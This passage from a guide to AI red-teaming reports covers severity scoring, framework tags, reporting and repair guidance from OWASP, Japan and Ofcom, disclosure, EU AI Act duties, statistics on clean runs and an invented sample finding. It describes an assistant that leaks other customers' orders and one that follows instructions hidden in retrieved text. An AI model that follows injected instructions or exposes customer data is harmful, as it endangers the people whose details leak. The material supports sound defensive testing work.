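| 0.3 to 0.5 | Low | Low |
| Below 0.3 | Info | Info |

A "High" rating can therefore cover two different results. In the Llama Scout test, a job advert in gendered language scored the maximum 1.0 and was rated High because bias findings can't be rated higher. A harmful-content reply that scored 0.7 would also be rated High.

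Some categories also describe a method instead of a harm, so the same reply could be rated Critical under "multi-turn escalation" but not under "refusal bypass".

The larger problem is that the score measures how fully the target complied with the attack goal. Severity also depends on who can carry out the attack, how many people it reaches and what happens to them. Here is the rule applied to three invented results at the shop, all in the personal information category:

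| Result | Score | Severity by the rule | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant gives a complete order for B, but invents it | 1.0 | Critical | Nobody's information leaked |
| A warehouse account can read one archived order | 1.0 | Critical | Few people have access, and only one order is exposed |
| Any customer can learn anyone's delivery day and street | 0.6 | Medium | A violent former partner could wait at the door |

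The shop should repair the third fault first, though the rule ranks it last. Dreadnode lets reviewers correct this by changing the fault's severity and recording their reasons, and then recalculates its totals. The shop should also keep the original ratings, or a later reader may mistake a reviewer's change of opinion for a change in the assistant.

The rule is more reasonable for a bare model like Llama Scout, where testers don't know who will use it or what it will be connected to. The rule can also put a long list of findings into a sensible reading order. For a finished application, the people who run it have information about access and consequences that the judge lacks.

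### What category tags show

Dreadnode also tags each finding with entries from published frameworks. OWASP's Top 10 lists cover common risks in AI applications, MITRE ATLAS catalogues techniques attackers use against AI, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework sets out activities for managing risk. The tags help a company send findings to the right team and count similar ones over time.

However, the software bases the tags on the attack's goal and method and doesn't diagnose the cause. If the planner reached both of the shop's faults with the same goal and method, the faults could get the same tags, even though one needs a permission check and the other a change to the search. One tag in the Llama Scout study, from the NIST framework, is described as "Measuring AI risk", which would fit almost any finding.

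Tags also give little information about coverage. A report with no findings under a category may mean the system resisted those attacks, or that nobody tried them. Testers need to list the attempts in each category alongside the successes.

HackerOne sells a similar mapping service. In *Advancing AI Red Teaming*, its solutions architect Gautam argues that labels made for traditional web software leave out context about how an AI agent failed, for example when an injection passes through several tools. This is a good argument for newer categories. Gautam adds that the mapping is not regulatory certification and doesn't guarantee compliance. The article gives August 2026 as the start of the EU's high-risk rules, but lawmakers have since postponed that date.

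### Three guides to reporting and repair

Impact assessment, reporting and remediation are the last three of the eight phases in OWASP's October 2026 manual. NeuralTrust's summary of the July draft describes them in more detail. The Japanese guide and Ofcom's paper cover the same stages with different priorities.

| | OWASP manual, July draft | Japan AI Safety Institute | Ofcom |
|---|---|---|---|
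| Report | Reproducible measurements, explained to executives, engineers and compliance staff | The red team reports the attacks and technical risk; the target's manager adds the business impact | Results and methods, in an easily read form |
| Repair | A way to detect each confirmed attack | An improvement plan that management approves | New safeguards, or cancelling the launch |
| Afterwards | Successful attacks become regression tests and monitoring rules | Management reviews progress; the red team tests again if necessary | A new test after every major change |
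| Circulation | Different audiences within the organisation | Strict security | As wide as possible |

The Japanese division of work suits the shop because its testers know how the leak happens and the head of customer service knows what a leaked address could do to a customer. The guide also asks testers to report whether the operator noticed the successful attack and to list high-risk scenarios they decided not to run. Of the three, the OWASP draft has the most concrete advice on keeping a repaired fault from returning.

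Experts told Ofcom that firms can find it difficult to add safeguards after receiving a report, and that some skip this step because they are eager to launch. One expert said firms are less likely to repair a flaw that takes more than 20 messages to reach, because ordinary users don't behave that way. But an automated planner can send that many messages at very little cost, so this is a weak reason to leave the flaw unrepaired.

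In Ofcom's fictional example, a first test of a social media chatbot takes 143 person-days, including 55 to run the attacks, 30 to analyse the results and 15 to draft the report. An automated planner might eliminate much of the 55 days, but the other work would remain. The estimate doesn't include repairs.

### Sensitive details and other users of the model

Ofcom wants reports circulated widely because buyers and users need to know the risks, and developers often keep their results private. The Japanese guide calls for strict security because a report can help an attacker. The shop can satisfy both by publishing a summary and keeping the exact messages in a restricted annex. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* recommends this split, along with cleaned-up examples and hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that lets a reviewer check later whether anyone has altered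 the annex.

Exported data needs the same protection. Dreadnode can export its findings as files for training safer models, and the successful prompts in those files would be just as useful to an attacker. The shop agreed that the testers would delete their traces after 90 days, so before then it has to move the few conversations it needs for regression tests into its own restricted store.

Some flaws affect more than one customer of a model. The lookup fault is the shop's own, so telling the model's provider would achieve nothing. But suppose the ticket leak happens partly because the model follows a certain kind of instruction inside retrieved text. The tester can try the same kind of instruction on the bare model with unrelated documents. If the model follows it there too, other companies that use the model may be exposed, and the shop has no way of knowing who they are.

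The usual approach is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder privately tells those who can repair the flaw and agrees with them on a date to publish the details. The provider can warn its other customers and may be able to block the attack for all of them. A date matters because retraining a model can take months and may never remove the weakness completely. Meanwhile, the other customers could restrict what their assistants can do with retrieved text. The shop's contract with its testers should permit such a report, since a strict confidentiality clause could prevent it.

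### What the EU requires providers to document

The EU's AI Act puts the heaviest documentation duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four obligations for these companies: evaluating the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping the model secure. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that the chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025 and that enforcement began in August 2026. Rules for high-risk systems will follow in December 2027, or in August 2028 if the AI is part of a regulated product.

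A voluntary code of practice describes how model providers can meet their duties. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI, signatories write a Model Report before releasing a model and give the EU's AI Office access to it. The report includes:

- all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, with how the provider ran and scored the tests
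- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- available reports from independent evaluators, or a justification if there were none
- the safety measures and their limitations
- the reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would fail.

It is a good idea for any red-teaming report to include random samples from the test as well as the planner's best prompts. The best prompts show how badly the target can fail, and the random samples let readers see what most of the test looked like and check whether the judge scored it sensibly.

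Signatories update the report when something seriously undermines their case for accepting the risks, such as a new tool, a near miss or a better evaluation method. Each update has a version number and a changelog. With some exceptions, they update it at least every six months for their most capable models. After a serious incident, they also record the chain of events and a root cause analysis, including the inputs used and any safeguards that failed.

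Signing the code may offer less legal protection than some summaries suggest. CSET says it gives a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators assume a signatory complies with the Act. But according to the European Parliament's briefing, only formal harmonised standards can provide that, and by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

The shop uses another company's model, so it doesn't have to write a Model Report. It may not see the provider's report either, because the code requires access for the AI Office but not for customers. A leak of made-up orders in a staging copy isn't a serious incident. But if real customers already use the assistant, the shop should search its live logs for the same fault, because a leak of real data could create duties under data protection law.

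### What a clean run supports

If the planner attacks the repaired assistant and finds nothing, the shop can say only that it found no failure within this scope, budget and method. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* likewise argues that a failed attack shows only that the testers didn't trigger the behaviour with the approach they tried.

A number can make this more precise, if the trials are independent and have the same chance of success, p. After n trials with no successes, the upper 95% bound is about 3/n. This rule of three comes from finding the value of p at which n failures in a row would have a 5% chance:

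(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. With no successes in 300 trials, the bound is 3/300, or about 1%. The bound also depends on the judge detecting every success. If it detects only half, the bound doubles to about 2%.

Replays of one message fit these assumptions, but a planner's probes don't, because the planner chooses each one after reading the earlier replies. Their chances of success vary, and many are near copies of one another. If a planner tried ten approaches with 30 rewordings each, and all the rewordings of an approach succeeded or failed together, it would in effect have run only ten trials, for which the upper bound is 26%. Even that bound assumes the ten approaches were independent, but the planner probably chose the later ones because the earlier ones had failed.

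The shop can get a valid figure by treating a complete run as one trial. It could divide its 3,000 calls into ten runs of 300, clearing the planner's memory and resetting the assistant before each. If all ten found nothing, the shop could be 95% confident that another such run had at most a 26% chance of finding a leak. That is less reassuring than 1%, and it applies only to this planner with 300 calls. The chance could be higher with a more persistent attacker, a better planner or next month's version of the assistant.

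### A model finding

The details below are invented. The exact messages are in the restricted annex.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Order lookup returns other customers' orders |
| Target | Staging build 4.2, 12 January; full configuration attached |
| Access | An ordinary customer account, chat only |
| Expected behaviour | The assistant reveals an order only to the customer who placed it |
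| Observed behaviour | The lookup tool returned customer B's order during customer A's session, and the reply included B's street and delivery day |
| Evidence | Full conversation and tool log in annex A; file hash recorded |
| Reproduction | 8 leaks in 20 replays, with a reset before each |
| Judge | Search for invented facts; a person confirmed all 8 |
| Duplicates | 26 leaks merged into this finding |
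| Severity | Critical: any customer can do it, it may affect every order, and it could put someone in physical danger |
| Cause | The tool doesn't compare the order with the logged-in account; a direct call without the model confirmed this |
| Limits | Not tested on the live shop, with staff accounts or in other languages |
| Owner and notice | Head of engineering, by phone on 12 January |
| Disclosure | Model provider not notified, because the fault is in the shop's own tool |
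| Fix | Permission check added to the tool in build 4.3, 19 January |
| Retest | Direct calls refused for all 30 test orders; no leaks in 20 replays of the original conversation or one replay of each of the 26 merged ones; A's own order still available in 20 of 20 tries |
| Regression test | Direct tool call on every code change; 20 replays on every change to the model, instructions or filters |
| Status | Closed on 21 January; the ticket leak remains open as a separate finding |
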